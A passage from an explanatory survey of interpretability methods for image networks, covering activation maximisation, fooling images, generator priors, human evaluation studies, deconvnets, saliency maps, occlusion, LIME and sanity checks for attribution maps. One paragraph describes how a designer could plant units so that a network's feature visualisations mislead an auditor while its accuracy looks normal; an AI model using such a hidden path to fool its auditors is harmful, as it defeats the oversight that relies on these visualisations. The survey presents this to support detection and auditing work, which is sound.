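Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty that grows with the squared norm. Their objective is one case of a general form that later work shares:

x* = argmax (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

R(x) is a penalty for images that the researcher considers unrealistic. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², where λ sets the penalty's strength. For the two-pixel unit with λ = 0.5, the search now converges to the best image, (1.2, −0.4).

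They also had to choose which number to maximise. A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

With only two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the confidence in the first class is 73%. If the second score falls to −1, that confidence rises to 95%, although the first score is unchanged. An image could reach high confidence by looking unlike the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score, and found that images made by maximising confidence were less clear.

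In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues favour maximising the softmax output rather than the raw score. An image with a high raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit. To interpret an image, a reader needs to know which objective produced it.

Simonyan's images contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces and cup handles, repeated across the frame in unnatural colours. Knowing the class beforehand made it easier to see an image as a picture of that class.

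### High confidence in static

A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found that an image can score highly for a class without being recognisable. They had hoped to produce images that people would recognise. Their program bred images by artificial evolution. It kept the best image so far for each class, altered a randomly chosen one, and replaced the best image of any class for which the altered image scored higher. In some runs every pixel could change independently, which produced images like television static. In others, the images were generated by a small drawing program that favours symmetry and repetition.

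| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, evolved static reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, but the patterned images had a median confidence similar to that of natural photographs. The team also used gradient ascent to raise the confidence and got mostly unrecognisable images that scored 99.99%.

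The patterned images contained features of the objects the network took them for. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the team erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. The team concluded that such networks tend to learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

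Their main explanation is that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The region it labels "baseball" can therefore extend far beyond images that look like photographs of baseballs. The number of pixels makes the problem worse. A colour image 227 pixels square contains 154,587 numbers. If a unit were linear with weights of average size 0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the unit's sum would raise that sum by about 15. A search can therefore reach a large activation through many tiny changes without producing a recognisable image.

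Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to reject these images by adding a "fooling images" class and retraining. The digit network was just as easy to fool after 15 rounds. The ImageNet network became much harder to fool, with the median confidence for newly evolved patterns falling from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the new class, so it had learned the program's style rather than what a real photograph looks like.

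The unconstrained search found inputs that activate a unit strongly, but these inputs revealed little about how the unit responds to photographs.

### Yosinski's four regularisers

The remedy was to add a natural image prior, a constraint that keeps the image close to the statistics of real photographs. Yosinski and colleagues applied theirs as an operation r after every step:

x ← rθ(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

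The parameters θ control how strongly r alters the image. This form is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because r can be any operation, even one that is not the gradient of a penalty. They tried four choices of r.

Decay multiplies every pixel value by 1 − θ, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. In the two-pixel example, a decay of 0.5 keeps the values from growing without limit. They go from (0.6, −0.2) to (0.9, −0.3) to (1.05, −0.35), approaching (1.2, −0.4).

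Gaussian blur removes fine speckle by mixing each pixel with its neighbours. Blurring is slow, so the program can do it only every few steps. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest why speckle appears. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds of information. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour fine detail.

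After decay and blur, almost every pixel is still part of some faint pattern that raises the activation a little. Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero, as measured by the combined size of their red, green and blue values.

Clipping by contribution removes the pixels that affect the unit least, whether faint or bright. Measuring the contributions exactly would require setting each pixel to zero in turn and running the network again, over 50,000 runs for every clipping. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its three colour values by their gradients, adding the products and ignoring the sign of the sum. For a linear unit the estimate is exact. In the image (1.2, −0.4), the first pixel contributes 1.44 and the second 0.16, so clipping would remove the second pixel before the first.

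Too much of any one of the four operations spoiled the image, and the operations interacted. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images, and chose four combinations.

| Decay per step | Blur width (pixels) | Steps between blurs | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | 20% | 0 |
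| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

They judged the third row the best single choice and used it for most of their published images. It uses no clipping and very little decay, so its smooth shapes come mostly from the blur. The second row gives fine detail, and the first keeps only scattered important regions. They recommended looking at all four versions together and reported that a viewer who does so can nearly always guess an output unit's class.

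These images changed the argument about what networks learn. Some synthesised beetles had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. The priors, such as blur and decay, contain no information about beetles, so this is good evidence that the structure came from the network. Yosinski and colleagues inferred that a network trained only to tell classes apart also stores something about whole objects, and that earlier images looked poor because their priors were weak. The images are weaker evidence about a typical unit, because the team chose the settings by eye and picked many of the published examples by hand.

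Other groups added their own priors. Some penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths an image but keeps its sharp edges. Others shifted, rotated or rescaled the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern remains only if it still activates the unit after these changes. Google's DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from the same kind of search, applied to all the units of a layer at once.

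### A generator as the prior

By 2016 researchers could replace these rules with a prior learned from photographs. In the work that supplied the lawn mower example, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. Its designers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations in layer fc6 of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Each reconstruction had to match the original photograph, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and be realistic enough that a third network could not distinguish it from a photograph.

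To visualise a unit, the program searches over codes, leaving the pixels to the generator:

y* = argmax (aᵢ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖)

G(y) is the image the generator G makes from code y. At each step, the generator produces an image, the network under study processes it, and the gradient is propagated back through both networks to the code, while their weights stay fixed. One change to the code can alter a whole object, so the search no longer has to build the object from independent pixels. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

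The results looked close to photographs, with single, complete objects in natural colours. But a generator trained on photographs will produce photograph-like images for almost any unit. Photographs of lawn mowers usually include grass, so the generator might have added the grass in the synthesised image even if the unit doesn't respond to grass.

Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by training three new networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of normal ImageNet pictures and 1,000 of altered copies. For the first network they cut the copies into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the copies. They then visualised the output units with the same generator. The images showed whole, sharp objects in realistic colours for the normal classes, and cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail for the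 altered ones.

So the generator does not impose whole objects and natural colours on every unit. The test does not show whether the generator adds smaller details that the unit ignores, which is the lawn mower problem. The test also does not cover things that the generator draws badly. Human and animal faces came out poorly, so someone relying on this method could underrate a unit that detects faces. The images also got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet. GoogLeNet's were worse than CaffeNet's, and those of ResNet, a 50-layer network, were worse still. A researcher comparing the three would partly be measuring how well the generator suited each network.

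They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, and they chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images. This is awkward for the whole approach, because the activation that the program maximises does not measure what the researcher wants from the picture. The resulting images therefore depend partly on the researcher's taste.

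### Several images for one unit

A single image can also mislead because a unit may respond to several different kinds of scene. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of the "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A search that starts from random pixels may combine fragments of both in one image, or produce only one of them.

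Their method first sorts the photographs that activate the unit. For an output unit, it takes the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and describes each by its activations in layer fc7. Standard statistical techniques reduce these 4,096 numbers to two, so each image becomes a point on a flat map, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. The program averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and starts an ordinary search from that blurry average. For the bell pepper unit, this produces separate images of a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

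For hidden units, the program starts from the 1,000 images that activate the unit most out of 50,000. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, and variety increased from the third layer up. One fc6 unit gave what looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 photographs included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may be a better description. Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the unit combines these things or the clustering had failed to separate them. Some other units in the fully connected layers produced the same yellow dog from starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck.

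The researcher chooses the number of groups, and ten groups will give ten images whether the unit has two preferences or fifty. The method also loses one advantage of synthesis, because it can start only from kinds of image already in the collection.

Variety in the training pictures also explains some odd results from the generator method. Its images for dog classes often showed patches of fur rather than a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with this problem and moved the photographs that showed the complete object in a standard pose into new classes. After retraining, the method produced a standing terrier for the new Irish terrier class. Only 4% of the original terrier photographs had shown that view. The comparable figure for table lamps, which had come out whole from the start, was 31%. The patches of fur were therefore an accurate picture of what the original terrier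 unit had learned to respond to.

### Do the images help people predict a unit?

Until 2020, the case for synthetic images rested mostly on how they looked to the people who made them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) measured whether these images helped people predict a channel's activations. Participants studied images that produced extreme activations in the channel, then answered questions that they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The study compared synthetic images, made with a widely used method by Chris Olah and colleagues, with photographs that also activated the channel strongly.

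Participants were right 82% of the time (±4 points) with synthetic images, so the images did convey information. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs. This advantage held in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for both randomly chosen and hand-picked channels. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy with synthetic images was 65%, again lower than with photographs.

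Photographs have a natural advantage for predicting how a network will respond to other photographs, although that is usually what people want to know. Synthetic images should do better at showing which part of a photograph causes the response, as in the lawn mower example. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering a patch of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation.

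Zimmermann and colleagues tested experts and a large group of online participants. People who saw no visualisations were right 60% of the time (±3 points), and Olah's synthetic images raised this to 68% (±4 points). Simpler aids, including strongly activating photographs, helped about as much. The eight-point gain is small for a method whose main selling point was that it isolates causes. The lack of any clear advantage over photographs is even more damaging, since photographs take far less work to produce.

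*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar experiment on nine vision models, using the two most common ways of showing what a unit responds to. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier for people to interpret, and the newest models appeared harder to interpret than older ones.

These experiments measure only how well the images help a person predict a unit's response. A synthetic image might still give an expert an idea that photographs would not. In the 2016 generator work, for example, the images synthesised for a unit that people had labelled as responding to television screens also included people on television. Such an idea still needs to be tested on real inputs.

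### Visualisations that mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how reliable the method is, including whether someone could make a network's visualisations misleading. Images made by gradient ascent differ from photographs in ways that a network can detect, so a designer could add units that recognise the difference and send the two kinds of input along separate paths. The network would classify photographs as before, but a search that started from noise would follow the other path and end at whatever picture the designer had built into it.

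An auditor who checked only the synthesised images, or only the network's accuracy, would have no reason for suspicion. It would help to compare how the layers below a unit respond to its synthetic image and to the photographs that activate it most. If the activations are quite different, the image is a poor guide to how the network handles photographs. An ordinary network could have the same fault without anyone intending it, because training on photographs doesn't directly constrain how the network responds to other inputs.

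Programs that describe units now mostly start from real examples, and generated images are used to test the descriptions. To check the description "dog faces", a program such as MAIA can generate a picture of a dog with its face hidden and measure the unit's activation. A generator's bias towards certain kinds of image does less harm here, because anyone can see what the test picture contains and the program measures the unit's response to it.

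### Images evolved for living neurons

Activation maximisation took its aim from neuroscience, and by 2019 neuroscientists had adapted the method for their own use. They could not use it directly because they had no gradient to follow. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe XDream, which avoids the need for a gradient by combining artificial evolution with the same family of generators that Nguyen and colleagues had used in 2016.

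XDream starts with 20 random codes. The generator turns them into images, the experimenter shows the images to the animal, and the neuron's firing rate is each image's score. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the codes, favouring those with high scores, to produce the next 20. Xiao and Kreiman report that in macaque monkeys the evolved images drove neurons in the visual cortex more strongly than a large set of natural images had.

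Recording time in an animal is scarce, so Xiao and Kreiman tested the details of the method on artificial networks, treating each unit as if its wiring were unknown. In one run of 500 generations, or 10,000 images, an evolved image produced an activation of 72.42 in an output unit of CaffeNet, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test on 100 units in each of four layers of several networks, and the evolved image beat every photograph in the vast majority of cases. A typical experiment on visual neurons shows an animal between 100 and 10,000 images, so they conclude that such experiments probably miss the stimuli to which the cells respond most.

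Replacing the random starting codes changed the final activation by less than 10% on average, though the images differed in detail. The generator mattered more, since evolving raw pixels without one worked as well for units in an early layer but poorly for most others.

A high firing rate is more useful to a physiologist than a high activation is to someone who already has a network's weights, because it shows that the cell can respond more strongly than anyone had seen. In both cases, the image must be interpreted carefully. For CaffeNet's loudspeaker unit, the evolved image had features that resembled those of loudspeakers but contained no realistic object, whereas the best photograph showed a loudspeaker. A living neuron also has no category name to check the image against.

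Other neuroscientists train an artificial network to predict a neuron's firing from the image, then use the network's gradient to run ordinary activation maximisation.

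## Tracing a decision back to the input

A preferred stimulus describes what a unit responds to in general. Explaining why a network called one photograph a Pomeranian requires knowing which parts of that photograph produced the answer. Attribution methods score every pixel, patch or word of an input by how much it contributed to an output. For images, researchers usually overlay the scores on the photograph as a map.

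Some of these methods send a signal backwards through the layers, while others change the input and run the network again. Their maps for the same photograph can differ, so a reader has to know how each one was made.

### Running the layers in reverse

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced single activations back to the pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. The researcher first runs a photograph through the network, chooses one activation, such as the highest in a channel of the fifth layer, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then reverses each layer in turn, down to the input.

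The deconvnet begins by unpooling. Pooling layers discard all but the highest activation in each neighbourhood, so the deconvnet stores the position of each maximum in a variable called a switch. If a 2-by-2 neighbourhood has 1 and 5 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row, pooling passes on the 5 and the switch records "top right". When a value of 3 is later passed back to that neighbourhood, the deconvnet puts it in the top right and sets the other three positions to zero.

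Next it rectifies, setting any negative values to zero, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct are never negative.

Finally, the deconvnet applies the transposed version of each of the network's filters. The original filter turns a patch of values into one number, and the transposed filter spreads one number over a patch in proportion to the same weights. Because the deconvnet has no weights of its own, it needs no training.

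After enough repetitions the signal reaches the pixels and forms an image that resembles a small piece of the original photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. The switch settings depend on the photograph, so the same channel gives a different image for each input. For this reason Zeiler and Fergus showed nine reconstructions per channel, next to the patches of photograph they came from. For one fifth-layer channel, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed the grass in the background.

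### Changing AlexNet on the evidence of its pictures

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to find two faults in AlexNet. The first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. The second layer's pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves at each step. They reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and its stride from 4 pixels to 2. The aliasing disappeared, and the first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones.

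The new network was also more accurate. All the figures below are for single networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet 2012.

| Network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 18.1% |
| The same, with the two hidden fully connected layers doubled to 8,192 units | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 16.5% |
| The same, with those two layers doubled to 8,192 units | 17.0% |
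| Revised network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 16.0% |

The revised network got about 800 more images right, lowering the error rate from 18.1% to 16.5%. A combination of six such networks reached 14.8% on the test set, the best published result at the time. The revision was the period's best evidence that looking inside a network could make it more accurate, but trial and error might have led to the same design.

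The revised network differed from AlexNet in more than the filters and stride of its first layer. It also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections between the channels of layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had left many out because its designers had split it across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus give no error rate for a network with only the first-layer changes, so their results don't show how much of the 1.6 points came from those changes.

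Only part of the diagnosis depended on the deconvnet. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can display them as small images, and Zeiler and Fergus note that this was already common practice. They needed the deconvnet to see the aliasing in the second layer. An engineer might well have tried halving the stride without seeing the pictures, since it makes the first layer examine about four times as many positions and so preserves more detail, though it requires more computation.

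Testing filter sizes and strides without the pictures would have been slow in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days to train one network on one graphics card, so trying four filter sizes with three strides each would have taken 144 days on that card, plus the extra computation for smaller strides. They used the pictures to narrow the search. They had no such guide when changing layer sizes, and the results were mixed. Adding channels to the middle layers cut the error by another half a point, but doubling the fully connected layers did not improve the copy of AlexNet and made the revised network worse.

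The pictures probably saved Zeiler and Fergus a good deal of searching, but the two researchers did not test whether tuning alone would have found the same design. That test would require comparing a team that had the pictures with one that had the same computing budget but no pictures.

### Gradients as maps

The 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, cited in the last section for its synthesised images, also used gradients to explain decisions about existing photographs. They took the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels and displayed its size at each pixel as a map, usually called a saliency map. The aim, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, is to find the pixels that have to change least to affect the score most. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward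 pass through the network.

Grün and colleagues found that this gradient method and the deconvnet are closely related. They differ mainly in how they pass the signal back through a rectified linear unit. The gradient method blocks the signal at any unit whose summed input was negative in the forward pass, because a tiny change to an inactive unit leaves its output at zero. The deconvnet blocks any negative signal coming back, whether or not the unit was active. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which applies both rules.

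| Unit's sum on the way up | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes down | Deconvnet passes down | Guided backpropagation passes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the first row was active and counted against the class, and only the gradient keeps this evidence. The unit in the second row was inactive, so a small change to it would not have affected the score, yet the deconvnet passes down a signal of 5. Guided backpropagation keeps only the third unit, which was active and counted in the class's favour.

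Grün and colleagues judged that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of those they compared. Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, but of the three methods, only the plain gradient is the derivative of the score. The two extra rules make better pictures, but it is harder to say what those pictures measure.

### Covering part of the photograph

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. (Zhou and colleagues adapted this to measure the receptive fields of units.)

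In Zeiler and Fergus's first example, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In the second, a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to the writing on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheels. In the third, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog. The last two examples show that the most active part of a network need not determine its answer, so displaying the channel with the highest activation may not explain a decision.

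The square also provided a check on the deconvnet. When the square covered the region that the deconvnet had highlighted for a channel, the channel's activation dropped. At least in these examples, then, the deconvnet had correctly located what the channel responded to.

Occlusion measures a real change in the output, but a photograph with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data. The network may respond to the square's edges, and Grün and colleagues found that the square's colour affected which regions seemed important. Occlusion is also slow, because a grid of 16 by 16 positions requires 256 runs of the network for one photograph.

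A small example shows how occlusion and gradients can disagree. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), an introductory guide, describes a basic method that multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value. Yosinski and colleagues used the same product to choose which pixels to clip. The unit from the first section has weights of 1.2 and −0.4. If its inputs are 1 and 2, its sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it outputs 0.4. Covering an input here means setting it to zero.

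| | Gradient × input | Output when covered | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second input | −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

By both methods, the second input lowers the output by 0.8. Gradient times input treats the unit as linear and gives the first input a score of 1.2. Occlusion gives it only 0.4, because the output cannot fall below zero when the input is covered. The first input therefore has a larger effect than the second under gradient times input, but a smaller one under occlusion. Both calculations are correct, but gradient times input divides the output of 0.4 into parts that add up to it, while occlusion measures how the output changes when each input is removed.

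Both methods can also fail on the same image. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and the "dog" score is the number of dog faces, capped at 1. A tiny change to either face leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere. Covering either face also leaves the score at 1. Both maps are therefore blank, even though covering both faces at once would lower the score to 0.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

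*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is based on covering several parts of the input at once. LIME works with any classifier because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or gradients.

To explain a decision about a photograph, LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches each copy kept. Finally, LIME looks for a weighted sum g(z′) = w·z′ that predicts the model's answers, by minimising

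Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the probability that the model gives the class for the altered copy z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to copies that are close to the original, where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the sum to K patches so that a person can understand it. One statistical procedure selects the patches and another sets their weights. They used K = 10 in their example for photographs.

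With the two dogs, there are four possible copies. The score is 0 if no face is showing and 1 otherwise. If LIME gives all four copies equal influence and allows a constant term, the best fit is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each visible face, so both faces now get credit. The fit is not exact. It predicts 1.25 for the original photograph, where the true score is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues note that users can be shown a measure of such errors along with the explanation.

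"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by using models whose reasons were already known. These were simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any review. LIME found over 90% of those features on average. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. The classifiers were far simpler than a deep network, for which nobody has a list of the correct features.

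LIME can also show that a model has learned something its designers did not intend. One classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations of its predictions included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On new web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

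In the paper's best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The team had built in this flaw to see whether people would notice it, although the example is often retold as the discovery of a hidden flaw. They showed 27 participants ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Participants said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

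| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, though almost half the participants had thought of snow without them. The flaw was also unusually easy to see, because an explanation made of patches can show a patch of snow. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME cannot explain that decision by hiding patches, because the tone covers the whole image.

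The explanation also depends on choices outside the model, such as which patches the program hides and how sharply it reduces the weight of copies that differ more from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting these local models. LIME is also slow. In 2016, it took around ten minutes to explain one answer from Inception, a large image network.

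### Where people look and where networks look

LIME's users recognised snow as a bad reason because they knew something about wolves. A group around Dhruv Batra at Virginia Tech tried to check networks against human judgement systematically, by recording which parts of a picture people use and comparing them with the parts a network uses. The task was visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a photograph, such as "How many players are visible in the image?"

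Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed crowd workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. The workers had to sharpen just enough of the picture, by rubbing it with the mouse, to make the question answerable. Other people answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures, compared with 80.0% from the original photographs, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything they needed.

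Das and colleagues compared these regions with maps from two kinds of network that have an attention mechanism. Such a network weights each region of the image according to the question, and the weights determine how much each region contributes to the next stage of processing. They reduced all the maps to a 14 by 14 grid and computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the squares rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

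| Compared with a human map | All questions | Questions whose human map did not favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network (question-level map) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Model of where people's eyes go when no one asks a question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not given |

In the first column, both networks do worse than a model that ignores the question. Most of that model's advantage comes from favouring the middle of the picture, where people tend to put the things they photograph. When Das and colleagues set aside the human maps that favoured the centre, the model's correlation fell below zero and the better network's map became the closest match, though its correlation of 0.114 was still very low.

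"Machines do not seem to be looking at the same regions as humans," Batra told *New Scientist*, according to Geere's TechRadar report, *Robots and humans see the world differently*. The measurements support him, but they do not show that the networks' answers rested on bad evidence. Das and colleagues note that people would probably still answer correctly if random pixels were blacked out, so many different sets of pixels may be enough to answer a question, and a network could use a different set from a person. An attention weight is also only an intermediate number in the network's computation, and the researchers did not cover the highly weighted regions to see whether the answers depended on them.

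In Nautilus, Bornstein illustrated this project with a network that had to determine whether a window had drapes. Instead of looking at the window, it looked first at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because windows with drapes were common in the bedrooms of its training data. Bornstein cites the paper by Das and colleagues, but the paper's text contains no question about drapes and no mention of a bed. The example may come from one of the paper's pictures or from a conversation with Batra. The process he describes also differs from the paper, in which both networks spread weights over the whole image rather than looking at one part after another until they have seen enough.

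Bornstein also wrote that the network answered "about as accurately as the best humans". The paper reports accuracies of 58.9% and 62.1% for its two networks, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. The human and network figures may come from different sets of questions, but a gap of about 18 points is too large to call nearly equal. Batra's broader point to Nautilus, that machines pick up facts about the dataset rather than the world, fits what Ribeiro and colleagues found with the discussion groups. The story about the bed supports it much less. Someone could test that story by covering the bed and seeing whether the answer changed.

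The same group ran that kind of test on a network with no attention mechanism. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) covered each square of a 16 by 16 grid, and removed each word of the question, one at a time to see how the probability of the original answer changed. The words that mattered most were usually question words such as "what" or "how", followed by adjectives and nouns. The number of times that covering something changed the answer also predicted whether the original answer was right, with 72% accuracy, which suggests that occlusion could be useful even when nobody looks at the map.

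Goyal and colleagues then compared two kinds of image map with the human maps that Das and colleagues had collected. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.173 for occlusion and 0.292 for guided backpropagation. This is odd, because occlusion directly measures what the answer depends on. Guided backpropagation may have found something that occlusion's grey squares missed. Or it may tend to highlight the outlines of prominent objects regardless of what the network is doing, and people also notice those.

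### Maps that survive random weights

Two studies in 2018 strongly supported the second explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, started from the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. Destroying the weights should therefore change any map that explains what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a linear function, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to show how an explanation can depend on a model's weights. The function's gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. One test replaced a deep network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. One version of this test randomised the layers cumulatively from the top down, until nothing the network had learned was left. Another randomised a single layer and kept the rest. A separate test trained a network on the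 same pictures with shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing true about what the pictures showed, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data, even though they had done well on other measures of quality. Such a map would look the same for an untrained network, so it can't help an engineer find out why a network makes mistakes.

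*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) shows mathematically why this happens. Consider a small patch x of a photograph and a layer of many units with random filters wᵢ. Let vᵢ be the random weight with which each unit contributes to the score for some class. The gradient with respect to the patch is

Σ vᵢwᵢ, summed over the active units

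About half of the vᵢ are positive and half negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave something like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative vᵢ and adds up what remains. A unit is active only if wᵢ·x is positive, which means that its filter partly matches the patch. When many such filters are added with positive weights, their differences average out and the sum looks like x. The method therefore redraws the patch even though the network has learned nothing. The vᵢ are different for another class, but the method again keeps only the positive ones, so the picture hardly changes.

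The deconvnet recovers the patch using its switches rather than information about which units were active. The switches record where the filters matched best, and so carry information about the photograph back to the pixels. The paper concludes that both methods essentially perform partial image recovery, and that plain gradient maps do not.

A sharp dog's nose in one of the 2013 deconvnet pictures is therefore partly a copy of the nose in the photograph, and its sharpness is not evidence that the network represents noses in detail. The location can still be right, as the grey square test confirmed in a few cases. The lower error rate of Zeiler and Fergus's revised network also does not depend on what the pictures meant. Grün and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from four networks and found that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. That comparison is hard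 to interpret because the networks also had different layouts, and layout alone affects such maps.

Multiplying by the input can have a similar effect. In the linear example, suppose the photograph is (2, 0), a bright pixel beside a black one. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), but gradient times input is (2w₁, 0), which highlights only the first pixel for almost any choice of weights. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, so even a network with random weights gives a map in the shape of the digit.

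### Replies, and the test as a routine check

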